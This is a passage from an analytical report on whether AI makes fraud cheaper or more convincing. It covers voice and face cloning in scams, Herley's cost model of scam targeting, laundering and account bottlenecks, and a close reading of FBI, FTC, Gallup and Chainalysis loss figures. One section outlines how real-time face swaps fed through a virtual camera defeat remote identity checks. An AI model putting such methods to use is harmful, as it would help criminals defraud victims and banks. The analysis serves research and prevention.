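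One of the accused, Jacob Soall, allegedly played many of the lawyers, reading from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". He had little need to sound like a particular lawyer if the employee had never met the real one.

Most of the group's targets seem to have kept their money. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempt on a New York investment firm in October 2024, in which an employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million before the operations department stopped it. If the successful thefts were about that size, about 45 of them would add up to $129 million. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, so it probably stole from no more than a few per cent of them. Many targets may have ignored the first email and never heard a cloned voice.

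### Lovers and celebrities

A romance scammer who uses stolen photos has a problem when the victim asks for a video call. Scammers have traditionally claimed that their camera was broken, made other excuses, or hired someone to appear on screen. The studio behind the AI dating apps described earlier still recruited real people for this in 2026. A gang that does this has to build its personas around the people it can hire. Face-swapping software lets any worker appear as the person in the photos, which saves money and lets the gang choose a more attractive persona.

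A face swap on a "verification" call is mostly a cheaper way to do an old job, because gangs could already hire someone to appear on camera. Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that calls with face swaps were common, but the money they bring in is hard to estimate because few victims ever learn whose face they saw. PPC Land puts 2025 losses from romance and confidence scams in which the victim mentioned AI at $19 million, which includes scams where AI only wrote the messages.

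In the closest case with a known loss, the scammer posed as a friend rather than a lover. CaraComp's *Deepfake video call* (2026) describes a scammer who used the face of the victim's friend on a video call, asked for money for an urgent deposit and got $622,000. The case appears to date from 2023. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it also has a reason to make such calls sound common.

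Faked celebrity endorsements are a weaker candidate for a new kind of fraud. Scammers could already put a famous person's photo next to an invented quotation, and a determined one could dub real footage or hire an impressionist. A deepfake makes the endorsement more vivid, but viewers can't ask it questions, and few could check with the celebrity even before AI.

CaraComp's *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026) describes a businessman in Kozhikode, India, who trusted a faked video of the country's finance minister and sent 14.5 million rupees (very roughly $150,000) in 30 payments. The video helps explain the first payment, but something else must have kept him paying, perhaps the rising balance and invented fees that investment scammers have long used.

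How well people spot faked faces depends on the material. Barrington and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people did no better than guessing with photographs of faces. With video, their accuracy ranged from slightly better than guessing to 80% or more for political speeches. A well-known politician's speech is easier to judge because viewers know how he talks and what he is likely to say. None of these studies directly tested a live call, where a bad connection can hide flaws but the victim can ask the caller to turn his head.

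### Faces that pass identity checks

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often let people open an account from home. The customer photographs an identity document, then takes a live video of his face, and software compares the two. Some systems also require him to perform an action, such as turning his head, to check that he isn't holding up a picture.

The older ways around this were to forge or steal a document, or to pay a real person to open the account. AI can generate the document, as the FBI warned in its annual report (covered in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026)), and it can supply a matching face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes a face-swap attack, in which the attacker sits in front of a camera while software replaces his face with another in real time. A "virtual camera", a program that the computer treats as a webcam, then feeds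 the altered video to the identity check. The researchers gave each attacker a false face of his own gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in these are the most likely to spoil the swap. They tested only six volunteers and two face-swap tools, so their experiment can't show how often the attack would succeed against a bank.

Some banks use software to recognise customers by voice. Tang and Groh point out that such software would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would hear as a different person.

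Identity-check fraud could affect the economics of scams more than cloning a relative's voice. Money mules have to be paid, may keep the stolen money and can testify in court. If a gang could open accounts with invented faces, it would need fewer mules and could cash out more easily. That would loosen the strongest limit in the argument that AI only makes fraud cheaper. But the invented face would still be a cheaper way to get an account that a person could have opened for the gang.

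Loss figures are hard to find here too. A false account causes no loss by itself, and when a scammer uses one to receive a victim's savings, the loss counts as investment or romance fraud. The nearest figure concerns employers. According to PPC Land, victims told the FBI they lost almost $13 million in 2025 to employment scams involving AI. The FBI described candidates who used false voices or faces in online job interviews, and thought they mainly wanted access to company networks.

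Security companies publish growth rates for the fakes they detect, often of hundreds or thousands of per cent, but these are poor evidence about losses. A company that caught two fake faces last year and 22 this year can advertise a rise of 1,000%. Its count will also rise if it signs new customers or improves its detector, even if scammers do exactly what they did before. The count leaves out the attacks the company missed, which are the ones that cost victims money. The company also has an interest in reporting large increases because it sells protection against these attacks.

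Vendors' other figures also need careful reading. McAfee says a clone made from three seconds of speech was an "85% match" for the original speaker. If that is a software score, it doesn't mean the clone would fool 85% of listeners. Tang and Groh found that listeners accepted clones less often than real recordings with similar software scores.

### Better props or defeated checks?

These cases can be read as an old kind of fraud in which AI makes the impostor more convincing. Brinsa argues this about the $129 million fraud in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*. He was struck by a line in the handwritten script for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement. The fake lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. AI may have made the "boss" sound right, but an old trick kept the employee from checking, because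 asking a colleague after that reply would have felt like going behind the boss's back.

The opposing view is that recognising a voice or face used to help people verify who they were dealing with, and that AI has defeated this check. A cloned voice or face adds nothing when the scammer poses as a stranger, such as a bank employee, but it helps when he poses as someone the victim would recognise, which used to be the hardest kind of impersonation.

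The two readings fit different cases, and we can tell which one applies by asking what would have happened without the imitation. The Arup worker already suspected phishing, so he probably would not have paid. That fraud was new even in the strict sense, because no gang, however rich, could have hired actors to pass as several of his colleagues at once.

Fraudsters were impersonating well-known individuals well before AI tools for it were common, but AI has made this much easier. About ten years ago, a gang posed as the French defence minister, with one man wearing a silicone mask on video calls, and took tens of millions of euros from wealthy people. In 2025, scammers used an AI copy of an Italian minister's voice to get nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, who later recovered the money.

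In Del Mastro's case, the imitation probably made an existing scam more effective. Some parents paid even when the scream was a stranger's, so presumably more will pay when the voice sounds like their own child. For fake endorsements and people hired to appear on romance scam calls, lower cost explains most of the change.

Even a perfect clone works only on a call that the scammer controls. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, advises people to hang up and dial a number they already have. Unless the scammer can redirect that call, he has to keep the victim too frightened to make it, as Del Mastro's caller did.

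## If fraud only gets cheaper, how much more of it follows?

If AI only makes fraud cheaper, more fraud will probably follow, because scammers can profit from targeting people who were not worth the effort before. How much more depends on how many such people there are and whether scammers can find enough accounts, advertising and money mules to reach them and collect their money.

### Why the Nigerian email is absurd

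Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website placed the fortune in Nigeria and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa. This seemed a strange choice, since by 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". A scammer who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could just as easily claim to be in Portugal or New Jersey.

Herley's explanation is that the email's absurdity drives away people who would waste the scammer's time. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a lot of correspondence and sometimes phone calls. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but the money from the extra victims would not cover the cost of all the conversations with people who never paid.

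Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails make money. It suggests that beginners may copy the Nigerian story because it is familiar and easy to use, while a few scammers earn more with other stories. In that case the absurdity is a sign of inexperience rather than a clever filter. The arithmetic behind Herley's argument still holds, because it requires only that scammers spend some time or money on each conversation.

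### When a target is worth pursuing

A scammer gains on average from a conversation when

**chance of success × gain > cost of the conversation**

(This is the earlier break-even formula in a simpler form. The gain here is everything the victim pays, before the scammer subtracts his costs.)

Suppose a victim pays $2,000. If a conversation costs $40 in wages, the scammer needs at least a 2% chance that the target will pay to break even. If it costs $1, a 0.05% chance is enough, which makes many more people worth pursuing.

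The same arithmetic decides which email the scammer should send. Suppose he can send a million copies of either an absurd email or a believable one, again with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Replies | Victims | Victims' total losses | Profit at $40 per conversation | Profit at $1 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd email | 100 | 5 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $9,900 |
| Believable email | 2,000 | 15 | $30,000 | −$50,000 | $28,000 |

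At $40 per conversation, the believable email loses a lot of money, because only 0.75% of the people who reply end up paying. At $1, it is a much better choice, and the number of victims triples. The scammer could have written the believable email without AI in 2012, but he could not have afforded to answer the replies.

The conversion rate, measured against the million people he contacted, has also tripled. Someone who saw only the number of emails and victims would conclude that AI had made the scam more persuasive.

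### How many more victims?

In that example the scammer holds 20 times as many conversations to get three times as many victims. The real ratio depends partly on how well scammers can already pick out likely victims. A scammer who could identify them perfectly would gain no victims from cheaper conversations, because he would already be talking to everyone he could defraud.

In Herley's model, each person either would pay or would not, and the scammer can be good but not perfect at judging which. He gives everyone a score based on what he can observe, such as their job or where they live. In Herley's main example, if you picked one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the first would have the higher score 90% of the time. The scammer works down from the highest scores and stops when the next person is no longer worth the cost.

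Herley used the model to show what happens when victims become rarer, but it can also show what happens when conversations become cheaper. Suppose a victim pays ten times what a conversation costs, and AI then cuts that cost by 90%:

| People who would pay | Share of them the scammer pursues before the saving | Share after the saving | Increase in victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 82% | 2.4 times |
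| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 36% | 8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 5% | 33 times |

(Herley calculated the 34% himself. The other figures follow from his equations.)

In the first row, the scammer approaches almost 12 times as many people but gets only 2.4 times as many victims. The rise was tenfold in the report's first example, which assumed the extra people were as easy to deceive as the original ones. In the last row, the number of victims rises more than tenfold because the scam was barely worth running before. If nothing else limits scammers, cheap AI should therefore cause the largest percentage increases in scams that very few people fall for.

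The model favors scammers by assuming that they know how rare victims are, have no rivals and can afford to keep going until they succeed. Herley gives the example of a scammer who starts with $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and finds one victim in every 1,000 attempts on average. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim, even if each victim would bring in far more than the $20,000 it costs on average to find one. If an attempt costs only $1, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 20,000.

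Criminals find it hard to borrow and have no investors to cover their early losses. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, compares them to people running a tech startup "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Cheaper attempts therefore let a small gang survive a run of failures that would once have put it out of business.

Cheaper attempts also make it more worthwhile to run many different scams. Suppose each potential victim would fall for only one of twenty stories. In Herley's example, a scammer who would catch 34% of potential victims with one story that could work on all of them catches only about 2% with the twenty stories, because too few people would fall for each one to justify the effort. Cutting the cost of each attempt by 90% raises that 2% to about 23%. The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 ran several kinds of scam, and cheap conversation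 may be one reason why such a mixture pays.

### When extra attempts add no losses

Suppose the scammer with the two emails sends a million emails a month, and his money mules can move only $10,000 a month. The five people who fall for the absurd email already use up that capacity. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to $1, his profit rises from $6,000 to $9,900, but he still can't collect from a sixth victim. He therefore has no reason to switch to the believable email, and victims lose exactly as much as before.

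Only a limit on how much money the scammer can move stops the scam from growing. It still grows if a launderer charges a commission, even a very high one. If the launderer takes half, each victim is worth $1,000 to the scammer, and the chance of success that makes a target worth pursuing doubles to 4% for a $40 conversation and 0.1% for a $1 conversation. The scammer pursues fewer people than he would without the commission, but cheaper conversations still make many more people worth pursuing.

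The supply of mules is also unlikely to stay fixed, because the scammer can offer them more money. At $40 per conversation, he would not pay anything for extra mules, because he would have no profitable way to find more victims. At $1, switching to the believable email would bring in another $18,100 in profit if he could move the money, so he could offer mules most of the extra $20,000 and still make a profit. How much fraud grows then depends on how many people will become mules for higher pay, and how many of them banks and police catch.

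The evidence on cash-out is mixed. *Plug and Prey?* examined which parts of cybercrime people can buy from specialised suppliers on anonymous online markets. Cash-out services had the most listings and revenue, so many criminals could evidently buy help with this step. But sales in these markets did not grow strongly, which suggests that other important steps remained hard to outsource.

Those figures are about a decade old, and the largest gangs now move far more money. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. A syndicate that can launder money this way may have plenty of room to grow, while a small gang that relies on a few people's bank accounts may not.

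### Accounts and advertising

Cash-out is only one of the things that can limit a scam. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Hughes and colleagues used its model of barriers, bottlenecks and saturation in their study of underground forums.

AI lowers one barrier to entry, the need for fluent writing, and helps scams grow by automating conversations. It does much less to ease the bottlenecks of finding accounts and buying advertising. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers often set up social media and dating profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. If a platform bans such a profile after ten conversations, the identity alone has cost $7 to $10 per conversation, however cheap the chatbot is.

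Advertising has a similar effect. The Reuters journalist who tested Meta's controls paid roughly $10 for each person who responded to his fake investment ads. If a scammer has to pay that for each target, a $40 conversation costs him $50 in total, and a $1 conversation costs $11. The chance of success he needs then falls from 2.5% to 0.55%, whereas without ad costs it would fall from 2% to 0.05%. Cutting the cost of conversation by 97.5% therefore cuts the cost of the whole attempt by only 78%.

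Scammers try to get around these limits too. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw much more discussion of residential proxies, which send internet traffic through ordinary home connections. Proxies and phone farms make one person's accounts look as if they belong to many people, but both cost money, so they loosen the limit on accounts without removing it.

### Victims' attention and rival scammers

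A chatbot can talk to any number of people, but each person has limited time. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment, volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI. Some of the AI's success may therefore have come from taking up time that volunteers would otherwise have given the human partner. Similarly, a gang that adopts AI may take victims from other gangs. Its income would then rise by more than the public's total losses do.

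Whether more attempts produce more victims also depends on why people fall for scams. In Herley's model, each person either would pay or would not. If that is right, once scammers have reached everyone who would pay, further attempts produce no new victims, though scammers may defraud the same people again.

Many scams work because they arrive at the right moment. A text about a missed delivery is much more convincing to someone who is waiting for a parcel. If each text has an independent 1% chance of fooling a person, sending that person ten texts raises the chance to 9.6%, nearly ten times as high. Scams that depend on unusually trusting people should therefore run out of new victims much sooner than scams that depend on catching ordinary people at a bad time.

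People may also become more suspicious as they see more scams. Hughes and colleagues found forum users speculating that the growing volume of commercial fraud would leave fewer new victims. In a typical 2026 discussion of their finances, users mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

These are signs of strong competition, but they don't show that harm has stopped growing. When a scam becomes cheaper to run, more people can try it, and they compete until most of them earn very little. Ten scammers who each earn little may still take more from the public than one who earned a lot. Saturation limits victims' losses only if extra attempts stop bringing in new victims or new money.

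### Are trafficked workers still cheaper than AI?

Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that trafficked labour still cost less than using AI through an API. An API lets software send requests to a model automatically, and providers usually charge by the amount of text. The insiders' account conflicts with the assumption in the examples so far that AI makes conversations much cheaper.

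Trafficked labour is cheap partly because gangs overcharge their workers for basic amenities and keep them in debt. One insider described a charge for "breathing seaside air". But the gangs also have to provide food, beds and offices, and secure protection from local authorities. A gang that already has a full compound saves little by automating one worker's job, but a new gang that starts with AI might not need a compound at all.

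A rough calculation shows how cheap AI has to be to undercut human workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coerced worker costs a gang $600 a month and handles 40 conversations at a time. Each conversation then costs 50 cents a day. An AI that sends 50 replies a day in each conversation is cheaper than the worker only if each reply costs less than one cent.

Long courtships make this harder, because the model has to reprocess some of the earlier conversation each time it replies. Gressel and colleagues' AI agent limited the amount of text by starting each day with short summaries of previous days and the last 20 messages, then adding new messages as they arrived.

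By 2026, AI could probably meet that target. In the German phishing trial, small AI models researched a person and wrote an email for about three cents, and a short chat message takes less work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that hackers' costs have also fallen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed this largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Scammers can use the same models and resellers.

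The insiders' statement is therefore probably out of date for ordinary conversation, but this evidence is indirect because it does not compare the full cost of an AI agent with that of a trafficked worker. Cheap access to AI can also be unreliable. Forum users complained about reaching usage limits, and Hughes and colleagues noticed more fraudsters pretending to resell access to Claude in 2026, evidently taking money from some people who wanted a cheap way to run scams.

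A gang can use AI to help its workers rather than replace them. If ChatGPT lets a worker handle 80 conversations instead of 40, the labour cost per conversation halves. Some gangs had already begun to try this when the insiders spoke. Whether losses rise depends on what the gang does with the time it saves. It could keep the same number of victims and use fewer workers, or keep all its workers and look for more victims.

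### A rise in hacking without new methods

Recent hacking attacks show how quickly criminals can respond to lower costs. According to Martin, the NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, and let them work on a larger scale. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. The NCSC makes the same point in the title of *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

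The timing is a reason not to rely too much on earlier evidence. Hughes and colleagues found no sign of major disruption to hacking in forum posts up to July 2026, but the rise that the NCSC described began only two months later. Cheap AI had already been available for some time, so its effect on crime may appear suddenly, once someone packages it into tools that other criminals can easily use.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks is not necessarily an equal rise in all attacks, because some of the hackers would have attacked without AI. Earlier in November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen hackers exploit correspondingly more of them.

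Lower costs may also increase scams less than they increase hacking. A scammer has to persuade each victim separately and then move the money, whereas a hacker can exploit the same weakness on thousands of computers until somebody fixes it. The NCSC's report is therefore good evidence that lower costs can lead to more attempts, but weaker evidence that scam victims will lose more money.

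## What do fraud statistics show about AI's effect?

Americans' reported fraud losses have risen quickly, but the statistics don't show how much AI has contributed. Losses grew faster in percentage terms in the three years before ChatGPT's release than in the three years after, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. According to one widely quoted figure, AI-linked scams earn 4.5 times as much as others, but that may only be because bigger gangs buy more AI tools.

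### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labels 22,364 of them "AI related", with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the scammer need not have used AI. The label would cover a complaint in which the victim mentions that a chatbot warned him about the scam. It would also cover an investment scam that promises profits from an AI trading program, even if the program didn't exist. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken action against similar offers, in which companies exaggerated how much money people could make with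 their AI products, according to its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

The label also misses AI use that victims don't notice. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers routinely use ChatGPT. Yet only 2.7% of the romance and confidence complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. A victim may notice a strange face on a video call, but a message polished with ChatGPT reads like one from someone who writes well.

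The FBI says that total investment losses, which exceeded $8 billion, demonstrate that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the figures don't demonstrate it, because they would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the cases that victims didn't link to it.

Gallup found a higher share by asking victims directly. In its survey, 12% said their household's most costly scam of 2025 involved AI or a deepfake. A direct question prompts people to mention details they might leave out of a complaint, but it also encourages guessing. The 12% represents fewer than 60 people, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Surveys and complaints therefore measure how often victims noticed or suspected AI, and scammers may use it far more often.

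### Do victims lose more when AI is involved?

The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $39,900, almost the same as the average of about $39,100 for complaints that the FBI classes as "cyber-enabled fraud". The average for all complaints was only $20,700, but that includes many from people who lost little or nothing, such as most of those who reported phishing, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative.

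Even that comparison mixes different crimes. The FBI's figures also allow a comparison within each type:

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
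| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |

Losses show no consistent pattern across types of fraud. Victims who mentioned AI lost more than average to investment scams but less to romance scams, where a more charming chatbot should help most. The FBI assigns each complaint only one type, so some romance-baiting is probably counted as investment fraud. The large gap for business email compromise is based on 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for it.

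Most of the overall difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud makes up about a third of the AI-related complaints that the FBI sorts by type, compared with 7% of all complaints. If each of these AI-related complaints had involved the average loss for its type, their losses would have totaled about $667 million. The actual total was about $799 million, or 20% more. The FBI's breakdown leaves out roughly 8,900 AI-related complaints, which had much smaller losses on average, so the 20% is uncertain.

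The 20% also doesn't show that AI persuaded anyone to pay more. Victims who lost their life savings have more reason to work out what happened and describe it in detail, so they may be more likely to mention AI. The payment method may matter too. Cryptocurrency featured in 83% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses, and it lets victims send very large sums that banks can't easily recall.

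### How much fraud goes unreported?

Most victims never complain to the federal government. Gallup estimates that Americans lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the $15.9 billion that consumers reported to the FTC and its partners. (The FTC's figure can't be added to the FBI's, because the FBI's complaint centre is one of those partners.)

Gallup got its estimate by multiplying the adult population by the share who said a scammer had personally deceived them out of money in 2025 (5.8%) and by their average loss ($4,371). A few very large losses push up that average. The median loss per scam, including scams that hit other household members, was $500. Because the estimate depends so heavily on a few people's losses, its 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

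People's memories may also distort the estimate. About 6% of adults said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, but only 24% said it had ever happened to them as adults. If scammers caught a random 6% of adults every year, the share who had ever lost money would pass 24% within five years. Perhaps scams have become much more common, or the same people keep falling for them. Respondents may also have forgotten old losses, or remembered an earlier scam as happening in 2025. Misdated scams would make the $68 billion estimate too high.

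Official estimates that try to correct for under-reporting vary even more. The FTC says fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, and cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* reports that the FTC's estimates for older adults alone run from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

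The range is so wide partly because people with large losses are more likely to report them. Gallup found that 3% of scams under $125 reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Large losses account for most of the money in the official totals, so dividing those totals by the average reporting rate overestimates actual losses.

The Consumer Federation of America has also applied a correction to AI fraud. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4%. The higher AI estimate contains no new information about AI, and it would be wrong if victims of AI scams complain more or less often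 than other victims.

Under-reporting also makes trends unreliable. If the share of losses that victims report rises from 10% to 12%, reported losses go up by a fifth even if actual losses stay the same.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's totals cover three full years on each side of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. (The figure for 2019 comes from PropertyCasualty360's *Top 5 types of cybercrimes and how they've evolved* (2024).)

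| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the dollar increase was larger in the second period ($10.6 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the first). The same figures can therefore be used to argue that AI made things worse or that it made no visible difference. The FTC's totals, which partly overlap with the FBI's, also grew more slowly in percentage terms after 2022.

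Slower growth doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the earlier surge had other causes. The pandemic moved much of daily life online in 2020 and 2021. The FBI attributed the 2022 jump to a near-tripling in reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022*. Without AI, losses might have levelled off after these shocks or kept rising just as fast.

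Another approach is to compare changes in the number of victims and the average loss. If AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, the number of victims should rise, and the additional victims should often be people with less money, who weren't profitable to target before. If AI makes scams more persuasive, the number of victims, the average loss, or both could rise.

The average loss per complaint rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, from about $12,900 to $20,700, while the number of complaints rose by only 26%. But the average was already climbing before ChatGPT. Security Management's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years* reports that complaints fell by 5% in 2022 while losses rose by half.

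The mix of complaints also changed between 2023 and 2025. Complaints about phishing, which usually involve little or no loss, fell by more than 100,000, while complaints about investment fraud rose by 84%. That change alone would raise the average loss across all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was $115,500 in 2023, $137,100 in 2024 and $118,500 in 2025, so total investment losses grew over those two years almost entirely because more people complained. Cheaper scams would produce that pattern, but so would scams that fooled a larger share of their targets, or victims who were more willing to complain.

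Losses from other types of fraud changed in different directions. Losses from government impersonation doubled between 2023 and 2025, and losses from fake jobs rose fivefold. Losses from business email compromise, which should benefit from fluent emails and cloned voices, grew by only 3%. Losses from goods that never arrived or that buyers never paid for fell by more than a third in 2025, although complaints about them rose.

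Banks and police can also keep losses down while scammers' tools improve. In 2025 the FBI and its partners froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers they tried to stop. Most of these efforts used to involve business email compromise, which may help explain why losses from it have barely grown. The FBI also warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't known they were victims, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million.

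Changes in record-keeping can hide any effect of AI in these statistics. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by a third. The FBI probably changed how it recorded complaints or ages, since a seventeenfold rise in one age group is hard to believe.

In 2024 the number of fraud reports stayed about the same, but the share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, according to the FTC. More persuasive scams would raise this share, but so would people no longer bothering to report suspicious texts that hadn't fooled them. The share is not a conversion rate, because the FTC counts only people who file a report, not everyone a scammer contacts. The sources of the reports also change from year to year. The FTC added 70 new ones in 2025, according to its *Consumer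 Sentinel Network News* (2026).

Cryptocurrency payments offer a check that doesn't depend on victims complaining, because anyone can inspect the public ledgers that record them. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presents figures from Chainalysis, which traces such payments and sells its software to governments and banks. Scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, and an estimated $17 billion in 2025. Their worldwide takings in 2025 were therefore no more than about 40% above any of the other four years, while the FBI's total tripled between 2021 and 2025.

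The two series measure different things. The FBI's includes bank transfers and covers mostly Americans, while Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has linked to scams. Still, the contrast suggests that part of the FBI's increase may come from more victims reporting fraud, or from gangs shifting to American targets, rather than from a worldwide boom in fraud.

### Do AI-linked scams earn more?

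Chainalysis also looked for scams whose cryptocurrency accounts had dealings with Chinese sellers of AI tools. These sellers, many of them on Telegram, offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. According to Burns Koven, scams with such a link took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without one.

| Measure | Linked to an AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
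|---|---|---|---|
| Average total takings | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average payments per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven interprets the extra payments as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and the extra money as a sign that it makes larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* also concludes that AI-linked operations reach more people and get more of them to pay.

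The figures don't support the second half of either claim. AI-linked scams took in about nine times as much per day as other scams, in about nine times as many payments, so each payment was worth roughly the same, about $135. That figure is approximate because it divides a median by an average. Chainalysis doesn't know how many people the scammers contacted, so the extra payments could have come from contacting nine times as many people, with no improvement in persuasion.

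It is also unclear whether AI caused any of the difference, because a gang that already earns a lot can afford more tools. Chainalysis also reports that scams that buy bulk social media accounts are 238 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those that use phishing kits are 688 times more effective. It is implausible that fake profiles make the same gang 238 times as good at fraud. Large operations are the ones that buy these things, and the same is probably true of face-swapping software. Chainalysis may also find links to AI sellers more easily for large gangs, because they leave more payments to trace.

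If AI does raise earnings, the data would understate the gap, because the comparison group contains many scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, and a gang that uses a free chatbot buys nothing.

Chainalysis could get closer to an answer with the kind of data it already has. It could track each gang's income before and after its first payment to an AI seller, and compare the change with that of gangs of similar size and age that hadn't yet bought from one. A sudden rise after the purchase would be much better evidence than a difference between large and small gangs. Even then, the gang might have hired more people and expanded in other ways at the same time, which could also explain the rise.

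### What data would separate cheaper from more effective?

Victims can report their losses, and a good survey can estimate the number of victims, but fraud statistics don't include how many people scammers contacted. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the number of victims rose because scammers made more attempts or because a larger share of them succeeded.

Social media and phone companies hold part of this information. When a platform bans an account for fraud, it could count how many people the account messaged, how many replied and how many kept talking for a week. Repeating Gallup's survey every year would give a rougher measure. In the first survey, 41% of adults said they experienced attempted scams at least once a day. If that share stayed flat while the share losing money rose, it would suggest attempts had become more successful.

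But even a higher conversion rate wouldn't prove that AI persuades better than people do, because cheaper conversations can also raise the rate, as in the example of the two emails. To measure persuasion alone, researchers would have to compare people and chatbots that gave similar targets the same amount of attention.

The scammers' own records could come close to this. If police seized several years of daily reports like those the Date Bait gang kept on its targets, researchers could compare the periods before and after the gang adopted AI by how many conversations each worker handled, what share of targets paid and how much they lost.

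Fraud losses in countries with small languages could help show whether AI has brought in new victims. If fluent chatbots removed the protection that Icelandic speakers used to get from their language, losses to long, conversational scams should have grown faster in Iceland after 2022 than in English-speaking countries. Bulk phishing would be a poor test, because scammers can reach many countries with ready-made templates. Burns Koven describes a kit called Lighthouse, which scammers used to create about 200,000 fake websites in 20 days, with targets in at least 121 countries.

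A sharp rise in fraud in Iceland could still have two explanations. Gangs that had never targeted Icelandic speakers might have started because translation became cheap, or gangs already working there with clumsy translations might have become more convincing. Counting the Icelanders who received a first message from a gang would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Holiday drops in scam payments can help show how far AI has replaced scam workers. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, according to Burns Koven, even after Chainalysis adjusts for seasonal patterns and longer trends. Chatbots can run through the holiday, so people in the region must still do some essential part of the work, whether that is talking to victims, closing the deal or moving the money. If AI takes over more of these jobs,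 the annual drop should shrink.

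## Does it matter for prevention which view is right?

Which view is right matters less for prevention than one might expect, because the measures with the best evidence work by stopping the payment, and a blocked transfer protects the victim however the scammer persuaded them. It matters more for deciding what advice to give the public and for predicting how much chatbot safeguards will help and whether raids on scam compounds will keep working.

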